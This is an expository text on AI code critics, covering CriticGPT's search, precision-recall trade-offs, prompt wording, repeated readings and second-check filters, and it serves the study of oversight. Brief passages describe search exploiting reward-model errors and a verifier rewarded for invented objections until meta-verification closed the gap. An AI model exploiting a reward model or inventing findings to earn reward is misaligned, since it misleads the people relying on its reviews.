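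If the reward scores follow the logistic formula that links reward gaps to preferences, a gap of 0.6 between the first two critiques means a contractor would be expected to choose the shorter one about 65% of the time. With a modifier of 0.4, the search still returns the longer one. That can be the right decision because contractors ranked critiques against each other, while a rater uses a critique to grade a program and may be harmed more by a missed bug than by an extra comment.

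But the formula adds the same bonus for every highlight, whether the comment is right or wrong, and has no separate term for hallucinated bugs. If the modifier is large enough, the search returns the critique with the most highlights.

### Critiques that no setting selects

Suppose the search also produced a critique with five highlights and a reward of 0.5. It has more highlights than the four-highlight critique and a higher reward than the six-highlight one, so neither is better on both measures. But the search would not select it at any value of the modifier, because its total is higher than the four-highlight critique's only when the modifier is above 0.7, and higher than the six-highlight critique's only when the modifier is below 0.4.

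On a graph with the number of highlights on the horizontal axis and the reward on the vertical axis, each critique is a point. For a given modifier, all points with the same total lie on a straight line, which slopes down more steeply when the modifier is larger. The critique with the highest total is the last point this line touches as it moves upwards. That point is always on the upper convex hull, the outline of a string stretched tightly over the top of the points. At five highlights the hull is at a reward of 0.65, but the five-highlight critique has a reward of 0.5, so no modifier selects it.

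This limitation applies to any rule that adds up weighted goals. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) shows that when a Pareto front curves toward worse values between its ends, weighted sums find only the solutions at those ends, whatever the weights. One way around the problem is to restrict the range before applying the weighted sum. *ParetoChat* (2026), an interface that helps people choose between competing goals, does this when a user asks for something between two earlier options. A critic's search could likewise take the best-scoring critique with exactly five highlights.

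For a critic that reviews many programs, however, a single modifier has an advantage over a fixed number of highlights. Suppose an extra comment would lower the reward by 0.1 on one program and by 0.9 on another. With a modifier of 0.4, the critic would include the comment only on the first program, whereas with a fixed number of highlights it would include the comment on both or neither.

More generally, if the same modifier applies to every program, no other selection from the same candidates has at least as many highlights in total and a higher total reward. Such a selection would have a higher combined total, which is impossible because the rule chooses the highest combined total for each program. The skipped critiques also matter less across many programs, because different programs switch to longer critiques at different values of the modifier. The average length can therefore change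 gradually even when the critique of a single program jumps from four highlights to six.

### The search depends on the reward model

This guarantee concerns the reward, which is only a prediction of how contractors would rank a critique. The false claim about the two dots in the /safedir program, for instance, sounds like a typical security warning. If the reward model gives higher scores to critiques that include it, the search will keep those critiques and build on them. Generating more candidates also gives the critic more chances to make the false claim.

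Research on a simpler method, best-of-N selection, shows how this limits a search. Best-of-N generates N complete outputs and returns the one with the highest reward. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), the reward model can only approve or reject each output. As N grows, the share of good outputs among those selected approaches

good outputs approved ÷ all outputs approved

and can rise no further. For example, let 30% of a critic's drafts be free of invented bugs, and let the reward model approve 90% of those drafts and 20% of the rest. A single draft is free of invented bugs 30% of the time. Choosing from four raises this to about 58%, and choosing from 28 raises it to 66%, where it stays however many more drafts the critic writes. If the reward model never approved a bad draft, the ceiling would be 100%, and wrongly rejecting good drafts would only mean that the search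 needed more of them.

Actual reward models give graded scores, and with these a larger search can also make the result worse. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, a larger N makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors. Errors among the highest scores do the most damage because the search returns the highest-scoring outputs. *Whether or Where?* (2026) found that, depending on these errors, drawing more samples can keep improving quality, stop improving it, or bring it back down to that of an unselected output. In its tests, the drop in quality was concentrated in code generation. Those tests selected among answers, so they show that the risk exists for code but don't measure it for critiques.

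CriticGPT used a reward model both to train the critic and to guide the search, and the two uses may require different qualities. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is optimal for best-of-N selection. In RLHF training, however, such a model can do worse than a less accurate one. Improving the reward model could therefore help the search without producing a better critic.

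When McAleese and colleagues used their reward model's scores to decide which tasks people should look at first, high-scoring critiques were more likely to have caught a problem and less likely to contain hallucinations. But all their reported search experiments used 28 candidates, so the results don't show whether a larger search would have kept helping or begun to favour convincing mistakes.

A related experiment suggests that a model that scores programs and a model that describes their bugs can fail on different programs. The researchers looked at the tenth of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong about whether someone had tampered with the code. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of those cases. The result doesn't apply directly to the reward model, which scored critiques rather than programs, but it is a reason not to assume that a scoring model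 will detect every bug a critic can find.

### The measured frontier

McAleese and colleagues traced the trade-off using four values of the length modifier, corresponding to the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of length among critiques generated during the search. They also ran the search with ordinary ChatGPT as the critic, guided by the critique reward model.

| Setting | CriticGPT: average highlights | ChatGPT: average highlights |
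|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2 | 4 |
| 25th percentile | 3 | 5 |
| 50th percentile | 4 | 6 |
| 75th percentile | 5 | 7 |

On naturally occurring bugs, the longer settings made CriticGPT's critiques more comprehensive but also produced more spurious claims. Results labeled simply "CriticGPT" use the 50th-percentile setting, which produces four highlights on average.

Without the search, the trained critic wrote much more precise critiques than the production version of ChatGPT, but they could be less comprehensive. Taken alone, this comparison suggests that training only moved the critic to a different point on the trade-off, but the comparison was uneven because production ChatGPT had received more data and far more training.

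For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with a training length and settings closer to CriticGPT's. To give this model a reasonable chance as a critic, they chose the saved version that caught the most planted bugs on a validation set. CriticGPT without search still had higher precision and recall on naturally occurring bugs, so at a similar level of training, the data collected for critique had improved the trade-off between the two.

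Someone choosing a critic in 2024 could have used production ChatGPT. Compared with it, the trained critic had higher precision but somewhat lower coverage, until search restored that coverage. The comparison with the less-trained model is more relevant to someone deciding what data to collect. It favours critique data, but it covers only one model family and one training budget, and CriticGPT's reward model had also learned from ordinary ChatGPT comparisons.

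Searching with ChatGPT as the critic improved its critiques and increased their coverage, but didn't reach the high-precision part of CriticGPT's frontier. The average lengths suggest that this was because a search can only choose among the critiques a model produces, and ChatGPT produced few short ones. Its shortest setting still averaged four highlights, as many as CriticGPT's default, because the percentiles came from what each model tended to write. Training had made short, precise critiques common enough in CriticGPT's output for the search to find them.

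The axes of the published frontier show relative scores, so readers can't tell from it what percentage of critiques contained a hallucinated bug at two highlights or at five. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that although their method reduced the rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, the absolute rate was still quite high.

Contractors judged only whether a critique contained at least one fake problem, so part of the rise in spurious claims would occur even if the additional findings were as reliable as the first ones. The frontier therefore can't show whether CriticGPT's additional findings were less accurate or whether there were just more findings.

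The frontier also leaves out correct programs. Both evaluation sets contained only programs with a known bug, so they can't be used to measure the clean-item flag rate, which is how often a critic flags a problem in a correct program. The search would do badly on that measure because it starts by forcing the critic to quote something and comment on it, so every candidate critique contains at least one highlight even when the program has nothing wrong. When the researchers tested critiques of ChatGPT answers that raters had called flawless, they used the trained critic without the search and followed up only the cases in which it had identified a problem.

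### How often contractors preferred CriticGPT

The preference results are for the default setting of four highlights. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons, with a 69% confidence interval of 59.6% to 65.8%. The 62.8% preference rate against human critiques, reported earlier, has an interval of 60.5% to 65.1%.

A 69% interval extends only about one standard error either side of the estimate. The more common 95% intervals would be roughly twice as wide, at about 57% to 69% against ChatGPT and 58% to 67% against people. Both are above 50%, so CriticGPT's lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the lead is less certain than the published intervals make it look.

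The two nearly equal percentages also imply that ChatGPT's critiques were about as good as human ones on these programs, at least if preferences follow the Elo model. On programs with planted bugs, however, contractors preferred both models' critiques to human ones, and they chose CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time. Planted bugs were closer to CriticGPT's training data and harder for people to spot, either of which could explain some of the difference. The figure near 63% is the better estimate for ordinary ChatGPT errors.

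The people in these comparisons were contractors from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower detection of planted bugs mainly to their making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs. The human critiques also contained far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than the models' did. Some of the difference in detection between people and models therefore reflects how much each reported, as well as how well each could read code.

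OpenAI attributes part of the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems. But overall preferences also reflect coverage, concision and style, so they don't show which setting of the length modifier is best. For example, a contractor may prefer a short, tidy critique that misses a serious bug.

McAleese and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to choose a setting directly, by collecting a separate set of ratings with the critic at each point on the frontier, training a model on each set, and comparing the models. They assumed instead that helping contractors catch more bugs would lead to better training data, though they noted that a critic could also introduce consistent new biases into the labels. The search let them change the balance between coverage and false claims without retraining the critic, but they wrote that they did not know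 which balance would help raters most.

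## Instructions, reporting thresholds and context

CriticGPT's search needed a reward model and 28 candidate critiques per program. Most people who use a critic have neither. They send the work to a general-purpose model with some instructions and control the result by rewording the instructions, choosing which findings to keep, or giving the model more to read.

These settings act at two stages. A critic has to notice a flaw, and then it has to report it:

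recall = share of flaws noticed × share of noticed flaws reported

A critic that detects 60% of flaws and reports half of those has a recall of 30%. A looser reporting rule moves the critic along its precision-recall frontier and can raise recall to at most 60%. Recall can exceed 60% only if the critic detects more flaws, which can shift the frontier.

We can't directly observe what a model has noticed, but Dong's records come close to showing it because they separate blockers from advisory findings. Over eight readings, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, commented on 34.5% of the defective functions and issued a blocker on 30.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 commented on 59.1% and issued a blocker on 3.6%. Terra therefore blocked 87% of the defective functions it commented on, and Sonnet blocked 6%. A looser reporting threshold would add a lot to Sonnet's recall and little to Terra's.

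Whether Sonnet or Terra catches more bugs depends on which findings count. Sonnet's recall was 26.4 points below Terra's (95% interval 15.6 to 37.3) when only blockers counted. It was higher than Terra's when any finding counted, and the intervals around the two rates don't overlap (47.3 to 70.6 for Sonnet and 23.6 to 45.5 for Terra). Under that rule, Sonnet also flagged 34.0% of the correct functions, compared with 19.3% for Terra.

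Terra flagged 16.0% of correct functions under the blocker rule, but none of the four rules Dong tried gives Sonnet a rate between 3.3% and 34.0%, so the two critics can't be compared directly at 16.0%. A rough comparison is possible by applying the any-finding rule to a random 41% of programs and the blocker rule to the rest. Sonnet would then be expected to flag 16.0% of correct functions and about 27% of defective ones. On these estimates, most of the 26-point gap comes from how the two models grade their findings. Sampling may explain part of the remainder, because Dong ran Sonnet at a setting that made its eight readings nearly identical, so repeating them added little.

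### Severity and confidence as thresholds

The gap in Sonnet's results illustrates a practical problem with severity labels. Two or three grades allow only two or three operating points, which may lie far apart. A numerical confidence for each finding would allow finer steps, but it measures how likely the finding is to be correct rather than how severe the flaw is.

A severity filter and a confidence filter would treat the three findings on the /safedir program differently. The true complaint about `startswith` and the hallucinated one about the two dots both describe a way to read forbidden files, so a critic would probably grade both as severe. A severity filter would then remove the nitpick about read-only access and keep the hallucinated complaint. A confidence filter might remove the hallucinated complaint, if the critic was less sure of it, but would probably keep the nitpick, which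 is true.

Some products let customers filter findings by both certainty and severity. *Code Review*, Anthropic's documentation for its pull-request reviewer, suggests asking for only "near-certain and severe" findings in less important folders. The reviewer tags each finding as Important, a Nit, or a bug that was there before the change. Customers can redefine Important for their own project, limit a review to five nits, or suppress new nits after the first review.

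A limit on nits saves reading time without hiding serious bugs only if the critic grades serious bugs correctly. In Dong's results, 61 of the 65 defective functions that Sonnet commented on received only advisory findings, and a severity filter would have hidden all of those findings. Some of them may have been unrelated to the actual fault. Dong also added a rule for grading findings. Over four readings, it changed Sonnet's recall by 0.9 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 4.5, so there is no sign that the rule corrected the grading.

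A critic's confidence scores can be well calibrated but rank findings poorly, or the reverse. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the findings are true, so that 80% of findings given 80% confidence are true. They rank well if true findings tend to get higher scores than false ones. Suppose one critic gives 90% confidence to findings that are true 60% of the time and 70% to findings that are true 20% of the time. Its scores are much too high, but a cut-off at 80% still removes mostly false findings. Another critic gives every finding 60%, and 60% of them are true. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate its true findings from its false ones.

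Good ranking therefore matters most for a threshold. Calibration matters when a team wants to calculate the cut-off, for example to show only findings that are more likely true than false. Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor ranking. A team can check a sample of findings at each stated confidence level and replace the critic's number with the measured share of true findings. This doesn't help if the critic gives true and false findings the same scores.

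### Telling a critic how much to report

In a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz called the number of issues to output "the most basic knob". GPT-5 moves along its precision-recall frontier depending on whether it is asked for every issue or only for serious bugs that the developer would surely fix. Developers can set the balance in the task instructions or in a file stored with the code, so different parts of a project can have different settings.

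An instruction to mention only critical bugs may affect both which bugs a model looks for and which it reports. The model may never write down the less serious ones, whereas someone can still go back and read findings that a filter removed from a finished critique.

The effect also depends on how literally a model takes its instructions. In guidance for its Claude Opus 5 model, Anthropic warns that if a review prompt contains "be conservative" or "only report high-severity issues", the model might follow it literally and report less. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, likewise says in its *opus 5 model review* that conservative wording lowers the model's recall. A phrase that did little harm with a model that followed it loosely could therefore keep many real bugs out of the report after an upgrade. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends assuming that a technique that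 names a model was measured on that model, and testing it again before using it on another.

### Telling a critic what to look for

Other instructions direct the critic's attention. Dong added one sentence to Terra's standing rulebook, telling it to find what the visible tests do not cover. Over eight readings, recall rose from 30.0% to 60.9%, a gain of 30.9 points (19.1 to 43.1). Flags on correct code rose from 16.0% to 36.7%, an increase of 20.7 points (12.8 to 28.8). Counting every advisory finding had raised Terra's recall only to 34.5%, so most of the gain must come from findings Terra had not written down before.

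Both rates rose, as they would in a move along the frontier, but recall rose more than it would have with random flagging. Flagging a random quarter of the programs that Terra had passed would also have brought the rate on correct code to about 37%, with a recall of only about 47%. Dong's pool of twenty readings by three models without the added sentence is a stronger baseline. It flagged 36.0% of correct programs and 48.2% of defective ones, so Terra with the sentence caught more defective programs at nearly the same false-positive rate. The intervals around the two recall figures overlap (48.6 to 72.5 and 36.7 to 60.0), so the evidence for a better frontier is suggestive at most.

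The new sentence also suited this benchmark unusually well, because every defective program had passed the visible tests and so every fault lay where the sentence directed the critic to look. The gain could be smaller on a project with few tests or incorrect ones. It does not seem to be limited to Terra, though. The same sentence raised Sonnet's recall over four readings by 20.9 points (10.8 to 31.8) and its flags on correct code by 8.0 points (3.4 to 12.7).

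It is less clear that the additional flags led to better programs. In a smaller comparison, the critic read each program once, and the model that had written the program then revised it once. The added sentence raised the number of defective programs flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. Across those programs and 56 correct ones, the share that passed the hidden tests after revision rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the interval, from −0.9 to 12.1, includes zero.

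A critic also needs to know what the work was supposed to do. Dong tested this on SciCode, a benchmark that divides scientific programming problems into steps, each with its own function and tests. At first the critic received the whole problem as the task, although the program it read implemented only one step. Without changing the programs, Dong then named the step's function as the deliverable, moved the description of the whole problem to the end as background, and exempted functions from earlier steps.

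| Critic, eight readings | Task as first stated: recall | Correct code flagged | Task reframed: recall | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.7% | 68.7% | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

Terra's flags on correct code fell by 32.7 points (22.4 to 42.8) and its recall by 14.8 (2.7 to 28.6). The fall in recall is less certain, because a second test that allows for related programs gives it a p-value of 0.0625. The new framing removed mostly false alarms, since deleting Terra's original flags at random until 36.0% of correct programs remained flagged would have cut recall to about 46%, far below the 72.8% it kept.

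Terra had objected to some correct code because a single step did not solve the whole problem. These objections described the program accurately and counted as false alarms only because Dong had stated the task wrongly. The same objection to a defective step would have counted as a catch, so some of the lost recall may never have reflected real detection.

Haiku, the model that had written the programs, did not benefit in the same way. Randomly deleting a third of its flags to reach 18.0% would have left recall at about 27%. The reframed task left it at 25.9%, so the new framing was no better for Haiku than random deletion. The same change of wording can therefore improve the frontier for one model and only reduce the number of flags another raises.

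### Asking for explanations and fixes

People often ask a model to explain its verdict, hoping it will judge more carefully. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tested this with five models on more than 700 programming tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each task came with a correct program and a buggy one. The researchers used three prompts. One asked only whether the code met the requirement, another also asked for a short explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

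After conversion of the study's reversed error labels, the HumanEval results are as follows, with recall before the stroke and the clean-item flag rate after it:

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% / 26.2% | 100% / 58.5% | 100% / 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6% / 26.2% | 98.8% / 34.1% | 99.4% / 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% / 25.6% | 92.7% / 23.2% | 94.5% / 34.1% |
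| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% / 35.9% | 85.4% / 31.1% | 95.1% / 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% / 57.3% | 93.3% / 86.6% | 93.9% / 84.1% |

Every model rejected more correct programs and missed fewer buggy ones with the longest prompt than with the shortest. The middle prompt made GPT-4o and Llama far stricter, but it made Mistral more lenient, with fewer false alarms and more than twice as many missed bugs. With the same prompt, Gemini had slightly fewer false alarms and missed slightly fewer bugs.

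Lengthening the prompt gave GPT-4o a poor trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms. On MBPP, replacing the shortest prompt with the longest prevented at most 19 misses and added 267 rejections of correct programs, or at least 14 for every additional bug caught. On HumanEval, randomly rejecting 64% of the programs that GPT-4o had accepted would have produced the same 73.2% flag rate as the longer prompt, with a recall of about 99%. The longer prompt did better than random rejection by only one or two programs out of 164.

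The model had to answer yes or no before giving its explanation. Unless it reasoned privately first, writing the explanation can't have helped it notice a bug in time to affect the verdict, so the request for an explanation must itself have made rejection more likely, as a lower reporting threshold would.

Contradictions between verdicts and explanations support the same conclusion. GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program but described it as correct in its explanation. Gemini contradicted itself 147 times, and in 88% of those cases it accepted a program but described a defect in it. A threshold on Gemini's verdict would therefore discard problems the model had already described. GPT-4o was also the judge that identified these contradictions, so the counts are approximate.

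Few of the false rejections were about style, readability or speed. The researchers sorted the reasons given in 4,190 of them and found that 48.2% claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would trigger it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement the task had not stated, 13.2% on a supposed error at a boundary value, and 11.7% on a misreading of the task. Telling a critic to ignore style or to report only serious faults would therefore leave most of these rejections in place, because a logic error sounds serious.

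Requiring evidence is better suited to these errors. The researchers suggest that a critic cite the requirement the code allegedly violates and give a specific input with the resulting output. Anthropic similarly advises customers to require a file and line number for any claim about how code behaves. The company says in its documentation that this reduces false alarms, but gives no measurements.

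The recall figures overstate how well the models identified bugs. On HumanEval, with the longest prompt, their explanations for rejecting buggy programs matched the actual type of bug in 44% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. Most of the five models were well behind the best available by 2026, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for current critics. It is still worth checking whether a current critic shows effects in the same direction, which a team can do by running it with and without a request for fixes on code known to be correct.

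### More context and more computation

Many early AI code reviewers received only the diff, the lines that a change adds or removes. A critic with only the diff can't check how the rest of the project uses those lines, so it may miss a bug that depends on another file or warn about a case that another file already handles.

Trębacz and colleagues tested GPT-5 with and without access to the full repository and the ability to run code. With both, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, so recall and precision improved. With a default prompt and only the diff, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also many false ones. The gain they plot for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex, can't be credited to repository access alone because that model was also trained for code review. They also don't separate the benefit of reading the repository from that of running code.

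Running code can improve both rates at once because it lets the critic test a suspicion before reporting it. On the /safedir program, a critic could call the function with /safedir/../etc/passwd, see the permission error, and drop the false claim. It could then create a file in /safedir_old, confirm that the function opens it, and report the real bug with a demonstration.

Extra material can make a reviewer less effective. Zeng and colleagues' reviewer caught fewer bugs after they added the output of static-analysis tools, and Anthropic cautions that a long file of review instructions dilutes the important ones. Trębacz notes that even with the repository, the reviewer often lacks the full environment in which the code runs and doesn't know what the developer intended, so it still has to guess. Dong supplied the intention by naming the step under review.

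More computation seems to help mainly with precision. Trębacz and colleagues tested a newer reviewer on issues that an earlier reviewer had raised in OpenAI's codebase and people had confirmed, varying how much computation the newer one could use. Even with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, it found a large share of the serious issues. More computation mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms. Less computation lowered recall more on code written by a model than on code written by people.

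The test contained only issues that people had already confirmed, a limit the researchers acknowledge. If the reviewer uses a larger budget to find something new, the test can't show whether the finding is correct, so extra computation could raise recall on undiscovered bugs without changing the score. The selection probably also favours small budgets, because an earlier model of the same kind had already found every issue in the set.

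CodeRabbit found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 5, where a very high effort setting increased precision but reduced coverage. The review command in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, works the other way. Its low and medium effort levels return only the highest-confidence findings, while the higher levels cover more and may include doubtful ones. The two are compatible because Claude Code's levels change the reporting rule as well as the amount of work. A test of whether extra computation improves a critic therefore has to hold the reporting rule fixed.

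## Repeated readings and second checks

A language model's output varies from run to run, so a critic that misses a bug on one reading may find it on the next. Repeated readings can therefore raise recall without new instructions or training. They also produce more false findings, which a second check may remove.

### How recall grows with more readings

Union recall is the share of flawed items that at least one of several readings flags. If each reading flags a flawed item with probability r, independently of the others, then all K readings miss it with probability (1 − r)^K. Union recall is therefore

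1 − (1 − r)^K

In Dong's main study, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the defective functions on a single reading. The formula predicts about 60% after eight readings, but the model flagged 30.0%, along with 16.0% of the correct functions.

The prediction is too high because some bugs are much easier to find than others. As an extreme case, suppose a critic always flags the same 10% of defective programs and never flags the rest. Its recall stays at 10% through eight readings. If it instead had a 10% chance of flagging each defective program on each reading, eight readings would reach 57%. For a given single-reading recall, any variation in how easy the bugs are to find lowers union recall, because later readings find more of the bugs that earlier ones already caught.

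Dong's published rates show that Terra was more likely to flag some defective programs than others. Dong averaged the results over every possible choice of readings, so the gain from the eighth reading comes only from programs that exactly one of the eight readings flagged. Dropping one reading at random loses each of those programs one time in eight, so the gain of 1.93 percentage points corresponds to 17 programs. Terra flagged 33 of the 110 defective programs at least once, so about half of its catches depended on a single reading. The other 16 programs received nearly five flags each on average. Terra was still finding new bugs on the eighth reading, so Dong reports diminishing returns rather than a plateau.

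Repeated readings help only if they differ. Dong ran the Anthropic critics at a nearly deterministic setting, and one of them changed its verdict between readings on only 3 of the 110 defective programs.

These are the operating points for several combinations of model and number of readings. The figures for four Terra readings are derived from the differences Dong reports between Terra and GPT-6 Astra.

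| Critic | Readings | Recall | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4 | about 21% | about 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8 | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 4 | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Three model families pooled | 20 | 48.2% | 36.0% |

Going from four Terra readings to eight raised recall by about 9 percentage points and the false alarm rate by about 5. Random flagging with the same increase in false alarms would have raised recall by about 4 points, so the extra readings did help tell defective code from correct code. The pool did little better than random flagging. Compared with eight Terra readings, it flagged 20 points more of the correct code and 18 points more of the defective code, while random flagging with the same increase in false alarms would have added about 17 points of recall.

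Using a stronger model helped more than adding readings. With four readings each, Astra, the stronger model, had 11.5 points higher recall than Terra (95% interval 2.9 to 21.3), and the rates at which they flagged correct code differed by only −0.3 points (−3.8 to 3.4). Dong labels this comparison exploratory.

Repetition is less useful when the first reading already catches most of what the critic can detect. On the scientific programs with the reframed task, a single Terra reading flagged 61.7% of defective programs and 19.8% of correct ones. Eight readings raised those rates to 72.8% and 36.0%. The extra readings added 11 points of recall and 16 points of false alarms, only slightly better than random flagging, which would have added 8 points of recall for the same increase in false alarms.

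Two checks complement each other best when they miss different faults. In Dong's study of scientific datasets, a conventional program written from the documentation flagged 92 of 140 faulty tables and no clean ones. The model flagged 65 faulty tables and 4 clean ones. Together they flagged 112 faulty tables (80.0%), with the same 4 false alarms. Most of the faulty tables that only the model flagged had mixed units or swapped columns. It flagged one, for example, because three atoms whose radii span 135 picometres cannot have a mean radius of 1.6. But it flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows. Dong planted all the faults, so the overlap could differ on data with naturally occurring faults.

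### One objection or a majority

The union rule flags an item if any reading produces an objection, while a majority rule requires objections from more than half of the readings. The table shows both rules for three independent readings, at three values for the chance that a reading produces an objection.

| Rule | Easily seen bug (60%) | Hard bug (30%) | Clean program (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 60% | 30% | 10% |
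| At least one of three | 94% | 66% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 65% | 22% | 3% |

Majority voting across repeated readings makes the critic more likely to report an issue that it flags in more than half of single readings, and less likely to report one that it flags in fewer than half. It therefore removes occasional false alarms, but also loses bugs that the critic notices only occasionally.

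Terra flagged 17 of the 33 bugs it caught in only one of eight readings, so requiring two flags would have cut recall from 30.0% to 14.5%. The published rates also imply that at most 15 of the 110 defective programs were flagged five or more times, so recall under a majority rule could not have exceeded 14%. Either rule would also have flagged fewer correct programs.

The number of objections across repeated critiques can also be kept as a score. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a critic write 16 critiques of each solution to a mathematics problem. A solution's score is the share of critiques that judge it correct. Their system generates 16 solutions, weights each one's vote for the final answer by its score, and can decline to answer when the scores are low. For the larger of their two solver models, weighted voting answered 63.0% of problems correctly, compared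 with 61.8% for a plain majority vote. These results measure how well the scores help to select an answer, which is easier than describing a fault. But a critic could apply an adjustable threshold to the same scores, with the union rule at one end.

Aggregation also helps when critics write separate findings about real pull requests. Dong cites a result from Zeng and colleagues' SWR-Bench that combining several review passes raises the F1 score, which is

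F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

But a higher F1 doesn't mean fewer false alarms. The best tool in SWR-Bench had an F1 of 19.4% and a precision of 16.65%. If aggregation doubled its recall, F1 would rise as long as precision stayed above about 12.3%.

### Filtering findings with a second check

A second check tests each finding separately before a person or program uses it. Suppose a share p of the critic's findings is real, and the check passes a share t of the real findings and a share f of the false ones. Out of all the original findings, pt are real and survive, and (1 − p)f are false and survive. After the check,

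precision = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

and recall is multiplied by t, if each bug has only one finding. For example, let 30% of the findings be real, and let the check pass 90% of real findings and 20% of false ones. Precision rises from 30% to about 66%. A critic with a recall of 60% now has a recall of 54%.

The check multiplies the odds that a finding is real by t ÷ f, which is 4.5 here, so precision improves whenever t is greater than f. If t equals f, the check is no better than deleting findings at random.

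The value of f depends on which false findings the critic produces, and a checker that makes the same mistakes as the critic will pass many of them. For instance, a checker that also overlooked what `os.path.abspath` does would confirm the false claim about the two dots in the /safedir program.

Suppose the checker shares the mistaken beliefs behind half of the critic's false findings, and passes 90% of those findings but only 20% of the other false ones. Then f is 55%, and precision rises from 30% to only 41%. A second round would raise it to just 45%, because most of the shared mistakes would pass again. If all the errors were independent, two rounds would raise precision to 90%, though recall would fall to 49%.

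### A test on static-analysis warnings

Static-analysis tools are good for testing the formula because they produce many false warnings, which companies already pay people to sort. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 warnings from a tool that Tencent uses on its advertising software. Company reviewers had confirmed 105 as real bugs, so the starting precision was 24%. The researchers then asked language models to identify the false warnings, and took the majority verdict of three runs.

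The results for Claude Opus 4 show how much the design of the check matters:

| Check | Real warnings kept (t) | False warnings kept (f) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 83% | 74% | 26% |
| Prompt with worked examples | 74% | 28% | 46% |
| LLM4SA | 72% | 11% | 68% |
| LLM4PFA | 88% | 6% | 83% |

The formula reproduces each precision figure to within a percentage point. The plain prompt lost 17% of the real bugs and hardly improved precision, because it also passed most of the false warnings. LLM4SA gives the model the warning with a large amount of surrounding code. LLM4PFA uses static analysis to extract the conditions under which the program would reach the suspected bug, and the model reasons about whether those conditions can occur together. LLM4PFA had the highest t and the lowest f of the four, so it lost the fewest real bugs and removed the most false warnings.

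With LLM4PFA, a reviewer would read about 112 warnings instead of 433 and lose about 13 real bugs. Tencent's developers said they spent 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, whereas the check took about 17 seconds and cost $0.12. But precision after filtering would probably be lower in daily use. Du and colleagues excluded warnings with missing code context, and estimate that more than 90% of all the tool's warnings are false. If 10% of warnings were real and t and f stayed the same, precision would be 62%. The excluded warnings may also be harder to judge, which would make t and f worse.

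The recall figures cover only bugs that the static-analysis tool had reported. A filter can't recover anything the first step missed.

### Rewarding a critic for real issues

Training can also include a second check, so that the critic learns to invent fewer problems. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to list the issues in a proof and then score it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

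Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs to provide the training labels. If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier receives

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

A separate term, R_format, is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. The first version of the verifier was trained on the product of these two terms.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the listed issues exist, so, like an item count, it can credit a critic for the wrong reason. Suppose the mathematicians scored a proof 0 because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. A verifier that objects to a valid step instead and also scores the proof 0 gets the full reward.

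Shao and colleagues closed this gap with what they call meta-verification. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's analyses on whether the issues were real and whether they justified the score. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades. Its grade for an analysis, R_meta, then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

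The analysis with the invented objection now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0 if the meta-verifier recognises that the objection is invented. If the researchers had averaged the score and quality rewards instead of multiplying them, the same analysis would still have earned half the maximum for guessing the right score.

On a held-out set of proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before. Because the verifier was trained to earn high grades from the meta-verifier, some of the gain may come from issues that the meta-verifier wrongly accepts as real. Grades from mathematicians who had not seen the training results would show how much of the gain came from real issues.

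The work also contains an example of shared mistakes. When the researchers asked a proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They addressed this by rewarding the assessment as well as the proof:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

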